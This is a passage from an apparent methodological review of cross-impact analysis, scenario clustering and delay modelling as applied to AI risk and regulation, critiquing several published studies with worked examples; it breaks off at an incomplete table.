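In the illustrative matrix, the loop between capability and competitive pressure takes one year, and the loop through rules takes five. If capability and incidents both rise in year 0, there can be five rounds of competition before rules begin to reduce incidents. By then, the rules apply to systems that are five rounds ahead of the ones that prompted them.

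This conclusion depends only on the lags, so it holds however strong the influences are and under any scale for the scores. Legislators therefore have a reason to write rules that can adapt to new systems, or to shorten the time a rule needs to work.

Cross-impact scores such as +2 and +3 don't show how far a feedback loop will have increased capability. Suppose each trip around the loop adds g times the increase that the previous trip added. After five trips, the original rise has grown to 1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵ times its size, which is 1.97 for g = 0.5, 6 for g = 1 and 20.8 for g = 1.5. At g = 0.5, the rise would never more than double, however many trips followed, while at g = 1.5 growth accelerates. The scores can't be used to choose between these values of g because they only rank the influences.

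Comparing two loops also ignores the rest of the matrix. Operators reduce their dependence on AI in the same year that incidents occur, which reduces incidents three years later. This correction is weaker than the one through rules but arrives two years earlier. Rules that follow the first incidents also start to reduce competitive pressure in year 4. The count of five trips around the loop is uncertain too, because a lag of 0 can mean anything up to almost a year. If pressure takes 11 months to respond, the loop takes nearly two years and runs fewer than three times in five years.

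### A simulation in which a delay changed the conclusion

Itkin tested whether a slow institution could destabilise a population that would otherwise be stable. The study concerns institutions in general, such as financial supervisors and content moderation platforms, and not AI rules in particular. In the mathematical part, each agent either conforms or behaves in a "radical" way that brings a benefit but risks punishment. The share x of radical agents follows:

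dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the net advantage of radical behaviour, C is the cost of punishment, and p is the probability of punishment, which rises with the share of radical agents that the institution saw Δ time units earlier. Without a delay, the share settles where the expected cost of punishment equals the advantage. In Itkin's numerical example, this share is about 63 per cent, and the critical delay is about 0.47 time units. With a longer delay, the share swings around the 63 per cent level. Itkin also proves that these swings stay bounded for the type of response he assumes.

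He then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities for 500 steps, and repeated each setting 50 times. He labelled a run "runaway" if more than 40 per cent of agents were radical at any point in its second half. The three types of agent responded to delay very differently:

| Type of agent | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | no runaway | no runaway at any delay |
| Reacts at once to the current level of alarm | all runs stable | 96% runaway once the delay reaches 8 steps |
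| Learns from past punishment | about 42% of runs stable | 66% runaway at 20 steps |

A regulator who tested the policy on reactive agents without a delay would have concluded that it works perfectly. With a delay of eight steps, the same policy almost always fails. The agents take advantage of periods when the alarm is low, and by the time the punishment arrives, many of them have already changed their behaviour. Learning agents are less prone to this because they remember past punishment.

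With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16 to 64 per cent as Itkin made the institution's reaction more abrupt. A larger k also makes things worse in the simpler example.

The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, and it has no data on real regulators. Its steps don't correspond to months or years, so we can't use it to judge whether a two-year delay in AI legislation is dangerous. Itkin calls his equation a "caricature, not a forecast". He also cites a 2012 study by Iijima in which delay doesn't affect stability in one class of models. The simulation does show that adding delays can make a policy fail a test it would otherwise pass. For AI, the danger would be greatest if developers quickly adjust their caution to the current strictness of enforcement.

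### Too many unknown numbers

Critics object that these models need numbers nobody has. The illustrative matrix has 17 influences, so a simulation needs 17 strengths, 17 lags and 5 starting values, or 39 numbers in total. The modeler must also choose between pure and gradual delays. CIB needs more scores in total, but it uses them only to see which state of a factor has more support, whereas a small error in a simulation can grow at every step.

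Modellers reply that they don't need to know the exact values if a conclusion holds over the whole plausible range. They can run the model thousands of times with different numbers and keep only the patterns that recur. They can also do without numbers. *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001) describes a method that compares quantities only with a few landmark values and lists every behaviour consistent with an incomplete model. For the delayed correction, these would include settling directly, settling after swings, and growing swings. The list protects a planner from overlooking a possibility, but it doesn't help her choose a policy if it contains both recovery and collapse.

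### Equations that decide the answer

A more serious objection is that the behaviour follows from the equations the modeller has assumed. In the delayed-correction example, each tightening of the rules stays in place until the authorities reverse it. Suppose instead that a permanent cause would produce an excess of 100 every year, and that the authorities set the rules afresh each year, removing 80 per cent of the excess in their figures:

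x(t+1) = 100 − 0.8 × x(t − 2)

The correction still has a strength of 0.8 and a lag of two years. The excess is 100 for three years, 20 for the next three, then 84, and it gradually settles at about 56. It would settle for any lag, whereas the original equation produces growing swings when the lag is two years or more. The modeller can't tell from a matrix score of −2 which equation to use.

The modellers can answer that these equations reflect a real difference between legal systems. In some, rules accumulate until somebody repeals them, and in others a regulator reviews them every year. A panel that only fills in scores may never discuss this difference, although it determines whether the delay is dangerous. The answer is convincing where the equation represents something people can check, like a review period. It is weaker for KSIM's exponent or the function f in fuzzy cognitive maps,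 which modellers chose largely because they keep values between 0 and 1.

### False precision

Simulations also tend to produce more decimal places than their assumptions justify. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) gives a "coexistence index" of 0.991 for a simulated future with moderate governance of AI, 0.320 for one without governance and 0.352 for one with excessive governance. The large gap between moderate governance and the two extremes may well be meaningful within the model. But a reader could easily take the 0.032 gap between the extremes as evidence that too much governance is slightly better than none. That ranking deserves attention only if it holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions.

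Defenders of simulation generally agree that nobody should treat such numbers as forecasts. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that simulating AI policies is valuable because it reveals unintended consequences and how companies adapt to rules. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) adds that none of the major AI governance frameworks systematically simulates the effects of regulation, so policymakers are in effect running an uncontrolled experiment. A simulation would improve on this only if it represented companies' responses reasonably well. A model in which companies simply obey the rules could make a bad policy look safe.

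Even a crude model can help a government decide what to find out next. In the delayed-correction example with k = 0.8, the system recovers from a shock of either 50 or 100 if the government acts on figures that are one year old, but from neither if the figures are two years old. A government in that position would gain more from faster incident reporting than from a better estimate of the shock.

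## What has been done with these methods on AI risk

Researchers have made little use of these methods on AI risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the well-established literature on risk management and system safety has been applied comparatively little to the most advanced AI systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes AI risk modeling as a field at an early stage, where scenario building and risk estimation often develop separately. Most structured scenario work on AI safety has gone into safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. This narrow scope makes them poorly suited to studying competition between developers or the pace of legislation.

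### A survey of 46 possible states

The most detailed study, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), divides the future of AI into 14 factors ("dimensions"), each with three or four possible states ("conditions"). Six factors describe the technology, including how fast it advances and how widely it spreads. Three describe race dynamics, the dominant class of risk and the main technical safety problem. The other five concern control, including who develops advanced AI, in which region and under what governance. An appendix defines every state. In an "arms race", for example, governments begin to control research and use leading companies as an arm of military power.

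The paper gives a total of 47 states and 15,116,544 combinations, but these two numbers don't fit together. Its own multiplication has four factors with four states and ten with three:

- combinations: 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544
- states: 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46

The table of ratings and the definitions of the 14 factors also list 46 states. A 47th state in any factor would raise the number of combinations to at least 18.9 million, so 47 is probably a miscount.

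Respondents rated how likely each state was and how much it would affect society and security. The study received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, and the paper suggests that fewer people answered the impact questions because these required more speculation. The study sought responses from university groups, AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), analysts of emerging technology in defence and intelligence, and online forums on AI alignment. Respondents reported their own level of expertise, and the ratings of those with only basic knowledge varied the most.

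On a scale of 0 to 100, a fast takeoff received the highest impact rating, 88. In a fast takeoff, an AI system at about human level improves itself far beyond that level within minutes, hours or days. An arms race followed with 86, and AI systems that seek influence with 84. Strong corporate safety standards and international cooperation were near the bottom, with 12 and 13. The highest likelihood rating, 78, went to the United States or Europe developing advanced AI first.

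The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although the paper often writes them as percentages. Respondents rated the arrival of advanced AI at 42 for under 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for later. These ratings add up to 151, and the date ranges in the appendix overlap by only a few years, which can't plausibly account for a total so far above 100.

The timeline ratings are now only of historical interest. They record what a mixed group of people thought in 2022, when the paper described DeepMind's Gato and Google's PaLM as surprising advances. The scenarios took their dates from these ratings, so a planner who reuses the scenarios today should replace the dates.

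### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues based their procedure on *general morphological analysis*. In the usual form of this method, a group lists the factors of a problem and their possible states, then rejects pairs of states that contradict each other. The combinations without any rejected pair become the possible scenarios. The group judges only whether two states can occur together, not whether one would help bring about the other.

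The paper changes this procedure by averaging the ratings of the two states in each pair. For example, human-level AI has an impact of 74 and a likelihood of 51, and a competitive takeoff has an impact of 50 and a likelihood of 55, so the pair receives an impact of 62 and a likelihood of 53. Even if we treat the original likelihood ratings as percentage probabilities, 53 can't be the probability that both states occur, because that probability would have to lie between 6 and 51.

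The paper reports that 1,120 pairs of states remained after redundant and inconsistent pairs were removed. The 46 published states form only 981 pairs across different factors. The analysis seems to have included three more states about superintelligence, which appear in one of its results and are listed separately in the appendix. Adding these would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than the paper reports.

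The authors then grouped the pairs with *K-means clustering*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, in this case four, and the program places a centre for each. It assigns every pair to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pairs, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. The authors assigned each state to the cluster where it scored highest and wrote a scenario for each cluster:

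| Scenario | Development of AI | Setting | Main danger | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | slow and decentralised | countries turn inward | misuse, especially cyberattacks | after about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | moderately fast, in several countries | companies gain power over states | institutions can't keep up | about 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | unexpected and widely distributed | many AI systems interact and adapt | systems with the wrong goals | about 2042 to 2062 |
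| Emergence | fast and centralised | arms race, outside the West | system failures and power-seeking AI | before about 2042 |

This procedure groups states that people rated similarly, but similar ratings are not evidence that the states support one another. *Emergence* combines a fast takeoff (impact 88), an arms race (86), arrival within 20 years (78) and centralised development (75). It is set outside the West, and respondents gave development in the Asia-Pacific region an impact of 66, compared with 20 for the United States and Europe. The setting may therefore reflect how threatening respondents found each region, and nobody had to explain why a takeoff would be faster in Asia.

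*Accelerating Change* has a similar problem. The authors note that its safety standards and governance improve despite the geopolitical environment, and they consider such unusual combinations useful because other scenario sets rarely include them. That is a fair defence, given their stated aim of widening people's imagination. But judging whether good governance could last under strong competition requires a method that weighs the influences on it, as CIB does.

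The 15 million combinations also barely affect the result. The paper calculates their number, but it clusters pairs and never checks whether whole combinations are consistent.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

Kilian and colleagues also calculated how strongly the ratings of different factors were correlated. One of the highest values, 0.993, was between race dynamics and the type of developer. These are the average ratings of the states in both factors:

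| Race dynamics | Impact | Likelihood | Developer | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 13 | 37 | Coalition of states | 15 | 38 |
| Isolation | 60 | 49 | Single country | 39 | 60 |
| Monopolisation | 71 | 63 | Company or research institution | 77 | 70 |
| Arms race | 86 | 67 | Individual | 56 | 31 |
| Average | 57.5 | 54 | Average | 46.75 | 49.75 |

It is tempting to conclude from the correlation that competition determines who builds advanced AI, or the reverse. The formula for a correlation between two series x and y shows why neither conclusion follows:

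r = Σ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₖ − x̄)² × Σ(yₖ − ȳ)²)

Exchanging x and y doesn't change the result, so r can't show which of the two influences the other.

At least three causal explanations would fit the same number. An arms race could change who develops AI, because the paper's definition of an arms race includes governments taking control of research. The type of developer could shape the race, because companies compete for customers while a coalition of states might share its results. Or the cost of computing power could determine both. In the first case, a treaty that calmed the race would also affect who develops AI. In the second, a government could try to calm the race by changing who develops AI. In the third, acting on one factor would not change the other.

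The correlation might not reflect any causal belief. If three respondents give race dynamics average ratings of 50, 60 and 70, and give developers 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is exactly 1. The respondents might think the two factors are closely linked, or they might just differ in how high they rate everything. The paper doesn't make clear whether its correlations compare respondents in this way, but either way they are correlations between ratings, not between events in the world.

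Averaging the states makes the correlation of 0.993 even harder to interpret. Cooperation counts as much towards the average for race dynamics as an arms race does, so a high average doesn't mean intense competition. Types of developer have no order from low to high. The correlation therefore can't show that more competition goes with more development by companies.

A cross-impact panel would instead judge the two directions separately and could give each its own sign and lag. The timeline factor in Kilian and colleagues' study gives the date when advanced AI arrives, not how long one factor takes to affect another, so it doesn't supply the missing lags.

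One of the strongest negative correlations, −0.76, is between risk and governance. It could equally mean that better governance reduces risk, that a dangerous world makes agreement harder, or that respondents who worry about AI also doubt governments. This matters for policy because a government might take the correlation as evidence for the first explanation.

A network of all the states with correlations above 0.6 had two tightly connected groups, one with mostly slow or distributed development and the other with mostly fast and centralised development. System failures, two problems of giving AI the right goals, and arrival in 20 to 40 years connected the groups. These states are central to how the respondents' ratings fit together, but they aren't drivers, because the network has no arrows and so no active or passive sums.

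### Is it cross-impact analysis?

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe the study by Kilian and colleagues as cross-impact analysis. The study's correlations seem to fit their account, in which cross-impact analysis establishes correlations and causal mapping determines causal influences. But Koessler and Schuett also say that experts must estimate how likely each event is if each of the others occurs. Kilian and colleagues instead told respondents to evaluate every state independently, and calculated the connections afterwards.

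The study is therefore a morphological analysis with added statistics, even by Koessler and Schuett's definition. Its list of factors could still save a cross-impact panel a lot of work. The factors' states have written definitions and, unlike many such lists, this one covers technology, politics and safety in similar detail.

### A proposal for AI developers

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other industries that companies could use to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They suggested that a company use cross-impact analysis to plan its strategy for the next year or several years. The company would list events such as rivals releasing new models, existing companies raising money and new companies starting up. Experts would estimate the probability of each event, first on its own and then assuming each of the other events happened. The company could then test how releasing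 its own model would change the probabilities and the likely scenarios.

Koessler and Schuett warn that cross-impact analysis is complicated and can take several months. They recommend starting with a few internal experts and existing software, and bringing in outsiders if the first attempt is useful. They prefer that experts give probabilities rather than scores from −3 to +3. With ten events, each expert would have to give 10 initial and 90 conditional probabilities.

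According to Koessler and Schuett, forecasters whom OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 said that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. In a cross-impact matrix, this would fill one cell, the effect of launch timing on competitive pressure. A full analysis would also cover how rivals' responses affect safety work, investment and later launches.

Koessler and Schuett couldn't find any empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis and, like Roponen and Salo, they warn that random runs may miss catastrophes. They "encourage" companies to use it, which is the weakest of their three levels of recommendation. They recommend causal mapping, and strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons.

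The proposal also relies on conditional probabilities, which measure association rather than influence. For example, rivals might often raise money in the same months as big releases because a technical breakthrough prompted both. The company would then overestimate how much its release would stimulate investment. It could reduce this error by asking experts what would happen if it released the model with everything else unchanged.

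### Arrows and loops without numbers

Unlike correlations, causal maps show the direction of influence. Koessler and Schuett describe two that concern AI. Cremer and Whittlestone's map from 2021 shows which technical advances might lead to transformative AI. In the map, internal representations, memory and the ability to account for things a system can't observe appear especially important, so progress in these areas could serve as a warning sign. An analyst with a cross-impact matrix would look for such factors in the active sums, but would also know how strong each influence is.

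Losi's 2023 map of feedback in AI regulation includes a link from ineffective regulation to less support for new regulation. This is a useful correction to the illustrative matrix, where more incidents always lead to stricter rules. If the public blames incidents on rules that didn't work, it may lose faith in regulation, and the balancing loop may fail. A single score of +3 can't represent both reactions, so a panel that found Losi's link plausible would have to make the influence of incidents on regulation depend on how well existing rules work.

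Causal mapping in its usual form doesn't provide likelihoods, though fuzzy cognitive maps are one way to add numbers. Koessler and Schuett consider causal mapping relatively simple and quick, which may be why they recommend it more strongly than cross-impact analysis.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) moves from correlations to causes. He studies structural risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with society and not from a single failure or attack, and names trust, power and incentives as the underlying forces. His example of a causal diagram uses plus and minus signs to show whether one factor increases or reduces another. For instance, race dynamics increase the chance of conflict, and disinformation reduces trust in the information environment. The diagram marks two reinforcing loops, one for the information environment and one for unequal power. These show how a crisis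 might grow, but the diagram doesn't mark the balancing loops needed to show what would stop it.

One of his historical examples shows why lags matter as well as signs. He argues that American restrictions on advanced chips led to a black market and accelerated China's own chip production. The restrictions might reduce China's access to chips at first, then increase its capacity once new factories are ready. If a matrix has only one score for this influence, whether that score should be negative or positive depends on the time horizon.

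Kilian also notes that oversight bodies often respond more slowly than AI develops. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) lists time lags and feedback loops among the behaviours of complex systems, and uses these ideas to examine how misuse of AI tools for uncertain problems could grow into a risk for society. Both works describe delays in words, but a simulation would need numerical estimates of their length.

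Kilian proposes a structural risk index that could supply some of the missing numbers. It would measure how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces have integrated it, how policy is changing and how much people and organisations depend on AI. Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100. He suggests using the results as starting conditions for simulations in which companies, states and malicious actors follow set rules. The index could also, for example, supply the starting value for dependence in a KSIM model, but someone would still have to judge how strongly dependence affects incidents.

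### A directed matrix of global crises

The largest directed matrix in this group belongs to the Cascade Institute's Polycrisis Core Model, which applies CIB to crises that affect one another across global systems. AI is only a small part of the matrix, which has 11 factors, such as the economy, violence, food and climate, with 45 states in all. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team spent 18 months on preliminary work before filling in the matrix.

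The later version that Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, presents has 1,832 scores between states. Of its 4,050,000 possible scenarios, only 11 are consistent. He gives details of three, each with a different state for information technology, the factor closest to AI:

| Scenario | Information technology | Starting points that lead to it | Share of all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
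| Illiberal blocs | unmanaged rollout | 1,674,576 | 41% |
| Mad Max | limited rollout | 688,451 | 17% |
| Hope Attractor | managed rollout | 51,733 | 1.3% |

In the third scenario, managed technology occurs alongside strong democracy, a rules-based world order and low violence. This suggests that managing AI well may depend on good institutions in other areas, which a list of AI hazards wouldn't show. However, the model combines competition between AI companies, the capability of their systems and AI regulation in a single factor with three kinds of "rollout", so it can't show which of these a government should act on.

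The scores also mean something different from those in the illustrative matrix. A score from −3 to +3 indicates how confident the team is that one state promotes or inhibits another, not how strong the effect is. A small effect that everyone is sure about could therefore receive a 3, and a possible catastrophe that few are sure about a 1. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that several influences cancel out, or that the team is too uncertain to judge. This is a serious weakness for AI, because the influences that people understand least may be the most dangerous, and the calculation leaves them out.

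The team also requires the scores from one state to all the states of another factor to add up to zero, a requirement Homer-Dixon calls critical. It usefully makes the judges consider which outcomes become less likely when another becomes more likely. It has no other effect on which scenarios are consistent, because CIB uses only the differences between those scores.

Homer-Dixon writes that, according to the model, the Hope Attractor "is real". The calculation shows only that this combination is consistent under the team's judgements. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also call the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, but a scenario's probability can't be read from its consistency or from the number of starting points that lead to it.

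The number of starting points that lead to a scenario is also sensitive to changes in the model. About 10,000 led to the Hope Attractor in the 2025 version and 51,733 in the 2026 version. The printed results from 2025 come from a rule that changes every misplaced factor at once, while the 2026 version changes only the most inconsistent factor, and only by moves the team allows in advance. The scores must have changed too, because the Mad Max scenario now has a different energy state, and the choice of rule doesn't affect which scenarios are consistent. A reader can't tell how much of the fivefold increase comes from the new rule and how much from new judgements about the world.

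The team acknowledges that its members' values influence their judgements, but expects errors in the scores to be largely unbiased and therefore to cancel out. That would be reasonable if the errors were independent, but people who work together for 18 months may well make the same mistakes. According to the 2025 report, the team is testing the model for bias and will publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that others can enter their own scores. Critics could then check, for example, whether the Hope Attractor still appears when they enter less optimistic scores for managed technology.

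The model largely omits time. The scores describe influences in 2040, while the climate states refer to warming by 2100. Homer-Dixon reports that one starting point leading to the Hope Attractor is only four steps from the present state of the world, two social and two material. This could help a planner see what has to change first, but a step could take a year or several decades.

### Catastrophes on a calendar

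*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators, including economic output and trade, from 2025 to 2075 under five scenarios: a technology boom that ends in collapse, climate catastrophe, runaway AI, a leak of synthetic organisms, and world war. In the AI scenario, the top 100 supercomputers all have quantum processors by 2045. Abrupt changes follow around 2050, and social groups that share the AI systems' aims help those systems become unstoppable.

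The model translates each story into changes in yearly growth rates. A high impact is a change of 50 per cent, a medium one 30 per cent and a low one 0 to 10 per cent. A shock usually slows growth without reversing it. For example, if a high-impact shock halved an economy's normal growth from 3 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent, after 25 years the economy would be 1.45 times its original size instead of 2.09 times.

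In the projections, the world recovers within 25 years from even a single deeply catastrophic event. Several catastrophes in quick succession around the middle of the period lead to a long depression, with no visible recovery by the period's end. If three to five catastrophes coincide and modestly reinforce one another, economic decline alone puts humanity on a path towards extinction. According to the paper, this path is a steep downward spiral that does not necessarily end in extinction, and the projections depend on many assumptions.

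Two of these assumptions matter most. The first is that most shocks only slow growth, which makes it easy for the model to produce recovery from a single shock. The second is how catastrophes interact, because the step from a long depression to a path towards extinction depends on it. A cross-impact panel would try to judge these interactions, and would need only 20 scores for the five scenarios, one for each direction between each pair. Experts might decide that a world war makes runaway AI much more likely because armies deploy systems too early, and that a climate catastrophe makes it less likely because there is less money for computing.

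### Directed influences and time

The table compares what these works contain. For Cremer and Whittlestone and for Losi, it describes causal mapping in its usual form.

| Work | Links between factors | Time | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | correlations without direction | arrival date of advanced AI | ratings of impact and likelihood |
| Koessler and Schuett's proposal | conditional probabilities | one horizon for all events | probabilities |
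| Cremer and Whittlestone; Losi | arrows from cause to effect | order of cause and effect | no likelihoods |
| Kilian's causal diagram | arrows with plus or minus signs | delays in words | index proposed |
| Homer-Dixon | directed scores with signs | influences in 2040, steps without duration | confidence from −3 to +3 |
| *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* | assumed interaction between catastrophes | curves from 2025 to 2075 | changes in growth rates |

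The Polycrisis Core Model scores influences in each direction but doesn't include lags. The cascading-risk scenarios give dates, but they assume how catastrophes interact. A panel could combine directional scores with timing, using Kilian and colleagues' list of AI factors. Scoring every influence between the list's 46 states would take 1,962 judgements, only 7 per cent more than the Cascade Institute's team made. Estimating one lag for each ordered pair of factors would add 182.

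## How to put delays into the matrix

A simulation can show whether a late correction makes matters worse, but it needs many numbers that an expert panel may not have. Supporters of the matrix reply that experts can record delays in it and keep the arithmetic simple. The idea is almost as old as the method, since Gordon and Hayward's 1968 formula gave late events less effect than early ones. Gordon also mentions that he, Rochberg and Enzer experimented with time series in place of "a slice of time".

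Most cross-impact matrices still leave out time. Asan and Asan (2007), in *Qualitative cross-impact analysis with time consideration*, call this a critical weakness because knowing when one factor affects another matters as much as knowing that it does. The schools disagree about whether a matrix with delays is enough to study timing or whether that requires a simulation.

### A strength, a shape and an impact time

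Gräßler and Scholle put three entries in each cell: a strength n, a shape that describes how the effect develops, and an impact time T. For most shapes, T is the moment when the effect reaches full strength. For a fading effect, it is the moment when the effect ends. The table shows their five shapes for a strength of 2 and an impact time of four years:

| Shape | Effect at time t | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
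|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | n | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progressing | n × t/T until T, then n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Degressing | n × (1 − t/T) until T, then 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed | 0 until T, then n | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Single impact | n at T, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The delayed shape is a pure delay, and the progressing shape is a simple gradual delay. Public alarm after an accident may follow the degressing shape. None of the shapes changes sign. Kilian's chip restrictions might first reduce China's access to chips and later increase its capacity, so they would need two entries in one cell, a degressing negative one and a delayed positive one.

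The active and passive sums use each influence's effect at the end of the horizon, so they can fall as well as rise as the horizon lengthens. In a demonstration with four factors, one factor's active sum falls from 3 at a horizon of zero to 2 at four years, while another's rises from 1 to 3.8. The first factor moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

This way of counting is awkward for single impacts. An impact in year 4 counts with a four-year horizon but not with a six-year one, although it happens within both. For a catastrophe, the analyst should instead count the highest effect reached at any time within the horizon.

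### Sums that change with the horizon

Gräßler and Scholle tried their matrix on "Bank of the future", a scenario project by Reibnitz about retail banking. The project has six factors: customers, competitors, legislation, technology, the economy and society. Without delays, technology, the economy and society seemed most important, while customers and competitors were mostly influenced by the others. Gräßler and Scholle then kept the strength of every influence but gave some a delayed or progressing shape, such as those among legislation, technology, the economy and society.

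For horizons of four years or more, the sums are the same as before. At the short horizon, the average falls to 2, and customers and competitors become critical factors. Legislation, technology and society now have sums below the average. The analysts would therefore select customers, competitors and the economy for a short horizon, but technology, the economy and society for a long one.

This is plausible, since a bank's customers can leave within months while a society changes over years. But it doesn't confirm the method, because the result follows from the delays that Gräßler and Scholle chose, and they report no data to support those delays. They also give two averages for the long horizon, 4.5 and 5.7, which can't both be right because active and passive sums always have the same average.

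In the illustrative matrix, suppose that every influence has the delayed shape, so that it counts in full once its lag has passed and not at all before then. Each cell below gives the active sum, the passive sum and the resulting group:

| Factor | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 and 4, critical | 6 and 5, critical | 7 and 5, driver |
| P | 6 and 2, driver | 6 and 5, critical | 6 and 5, driver |
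| D | 1 and 6, dependent | 2 and 7, dependent | 5 and 7, dependent |
| I | 1 and 2, buffering | 4 and 2, buffering | 4 and 6, dependent |
| R | 0 and 0, buffering | 4 and 3, buffering | 6 and 5, driver |
| Average | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

At horizons of three years or more, the sums equal those without lags. Binding rules change from a buffering factor to a driver only because the horizon lengthens, since the panel's judgements stay the same. A minister who looks one year ahead would see no reason for binding rules, while one who looks three years ahead would put them near the top of the list.

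The one-year result for rules holds under any scoring scale, because no direct influence reaches or leaves them within a year. The later results depend on the scale. If a strong influence counts as 5 instead of 3, rules are a dependent factor at three years. The shape also matters. If every lagged influence grew steadily over its lag instead of arriving all at once, rules would become a driver a year earlier, with sums of 5.3 and 4.3 at two years against an average of 5.2.

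The sums in the table also hold only if every factor changes today. For example, rules have an active sum of 4 at two years only if legislators tighten them now. If legislators wait until incidents rise, the new rules are in place two years after the rise. They reduce capability, pressure and dependence four years after it, and directly reduce incidents five years after it. Sums by horizon therefore suit a government deciding what to do today, but they show effects too early for a government that only reacts.

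### Finding the fastest route

A chain of influences can take effect before a direct influence does. Gräßler and Scholle count a chain only if its total delay fits within the time horizon. In their four-factor demonstration, a horizon of four years includes two chains that take three years but excludes both feedback loops, which take five.

Asan and Asan's method deals with chains more systematically. It begins with a lag for every pair of factors, revises the cross-impact matrix, and weights the revised influences by time to find each factor's role. According to Gräßler and Scholle, it relies on the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard procedure for finding shortest paths. If L(i, j) is the shortest time found so far from factor i to factor j, the procedure tries every factor k in turn as a stop on the way:

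L(i, j) ← min( L(i, j), L(i, k) + L(k, j) )

Once every factor has had its turn as k, L(i, j) is the shortest time for each pair. These are the results in years for the illustrative matrix. An asterisk marks a chain that is faster than the direct influence, or that connects two factors without one:

| From ↓ / to → | C | P | D | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | – | 0 | 0* | 0 | 2* |
| **P** | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3* |
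| **D** | 1 | 1* | – | 1* | 3 |
| **I** | 1* | 1* | 0 | – | 2 |
| **R** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2* | – |

Capability affects rules within two years through incidents, but takes three years to affect them directly. Watching for incidents can therefore give early warning of new legislation, even if legislators also respond to capability directly. Indirect chains are faster than the direct influence in five of the 17 pairs that have one, and they connect all three pairs that have no direct influence.

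A slower route may have a stronger effect than the fastest one and decide the outcome. Higher capability slightly reduces dependence within the same year by causing incidents that lead operators to switch systems off. Its direct influence arrives a year later and strongly increases dependence (+3). An analyst who kept only the shortest times would get the direction of the main effect wrong.

MICMAC can't supply the missing strengths, because it groups chains by their number of steps, and steps take different amounts of time. Gräßler and Scholle consider it unsuitable for their matrix and want to investigate Floyd–Warshall instead. But a small change would let the multiplication keep track of time. If we write each score with a placeholder z and use the lag as its exponent, the exponents add up along each chain. The three two-step chains from competitive pressure to rules, through capability,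 dependence and incidents, give:

(3z)(1z³) + (2z)(1z³) + (1z)(3z²) = 3z³ + 5z⁴

MICMAC's total of 8 for this pair consists of 3 points that arrive after three years and 5 that arrive after four. A planner with a three-year horizon would count only the first 3 points, all of which come through incidents.

### Weighting slow influences

Weighting influences by time penalises slow ones permanently, whereas leaving them out until their lag has passed excludes them only temporarily. Suppose, for illustration, we divide every score in the matrix by one plus its lag in years. Rules then have an active sum of 1.8 and a passive sum of 1.5, against an average of 2.6, so they would be a buffering factor at any horizon. That may suit someone who needs quick results, but a planner looking 20 years ahead would miss the factor with the largest total influence on serious incidents.

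Servati, Ghodsypour and Soleimani (2016), in *Application of Advanced Impact Analysis in Developing Iran's Gas Industry Scenarios*, used a method of this type, based on ADVIAN. Experts compared 20 factors in two matrices, one for strength and one for time, which required up to 760 judgements. The researchers then calculated a single revised matrix from the two. Domestic and commercial demand had the largest active sum and export capacity the largest passive sum.

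A reader of the revised matrix can't tell whether a low number means a weak influence or a slow one. This matters for AI regulation because a government can speed up a slow rule by shortening procedures, but that won't help if the rule is weak. The two original matrices should stay available next to the revised one.

### Delays that nobody knows exactly

Experts may be comfortable estimating a delay as "about two years" but not as exactly two. Jeong and Kim (1997), in *A qualitative cross-impact approach to find the key technology*, observe that experts prefer to make predictions in words or fuzzy values. Their method represents the whole matrix as fuzzy relations. Gräßler and Scholle cite this work as an example of using fuzzy numbers to analyse delays.

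A common type is the triangular fuzzy number, which consists of the lowest possible, most plausible and highest possible values. Every value in this range has a *membership* from 0 to 1, which measures how well it fits the description. Membership rises linearly from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the most plausible one, then falls linearly to 0 at the highest.

Suppose a panel describes the delay from incidents to rules as (1, 2, 4) years and the delay from rules to incidents as (2, 3, 5). To add fuzzy delays, we add the corresponding numbers, so the whole loop takes (3, 5, 9) years. We can then calculate how possible and how certain it is that the loop finishes within a given horizon. The possibility is the highest membership of any duration within the horizon, and the certainty is 1 minus the highest membership of any duration beyond it.

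| Horizon in years | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
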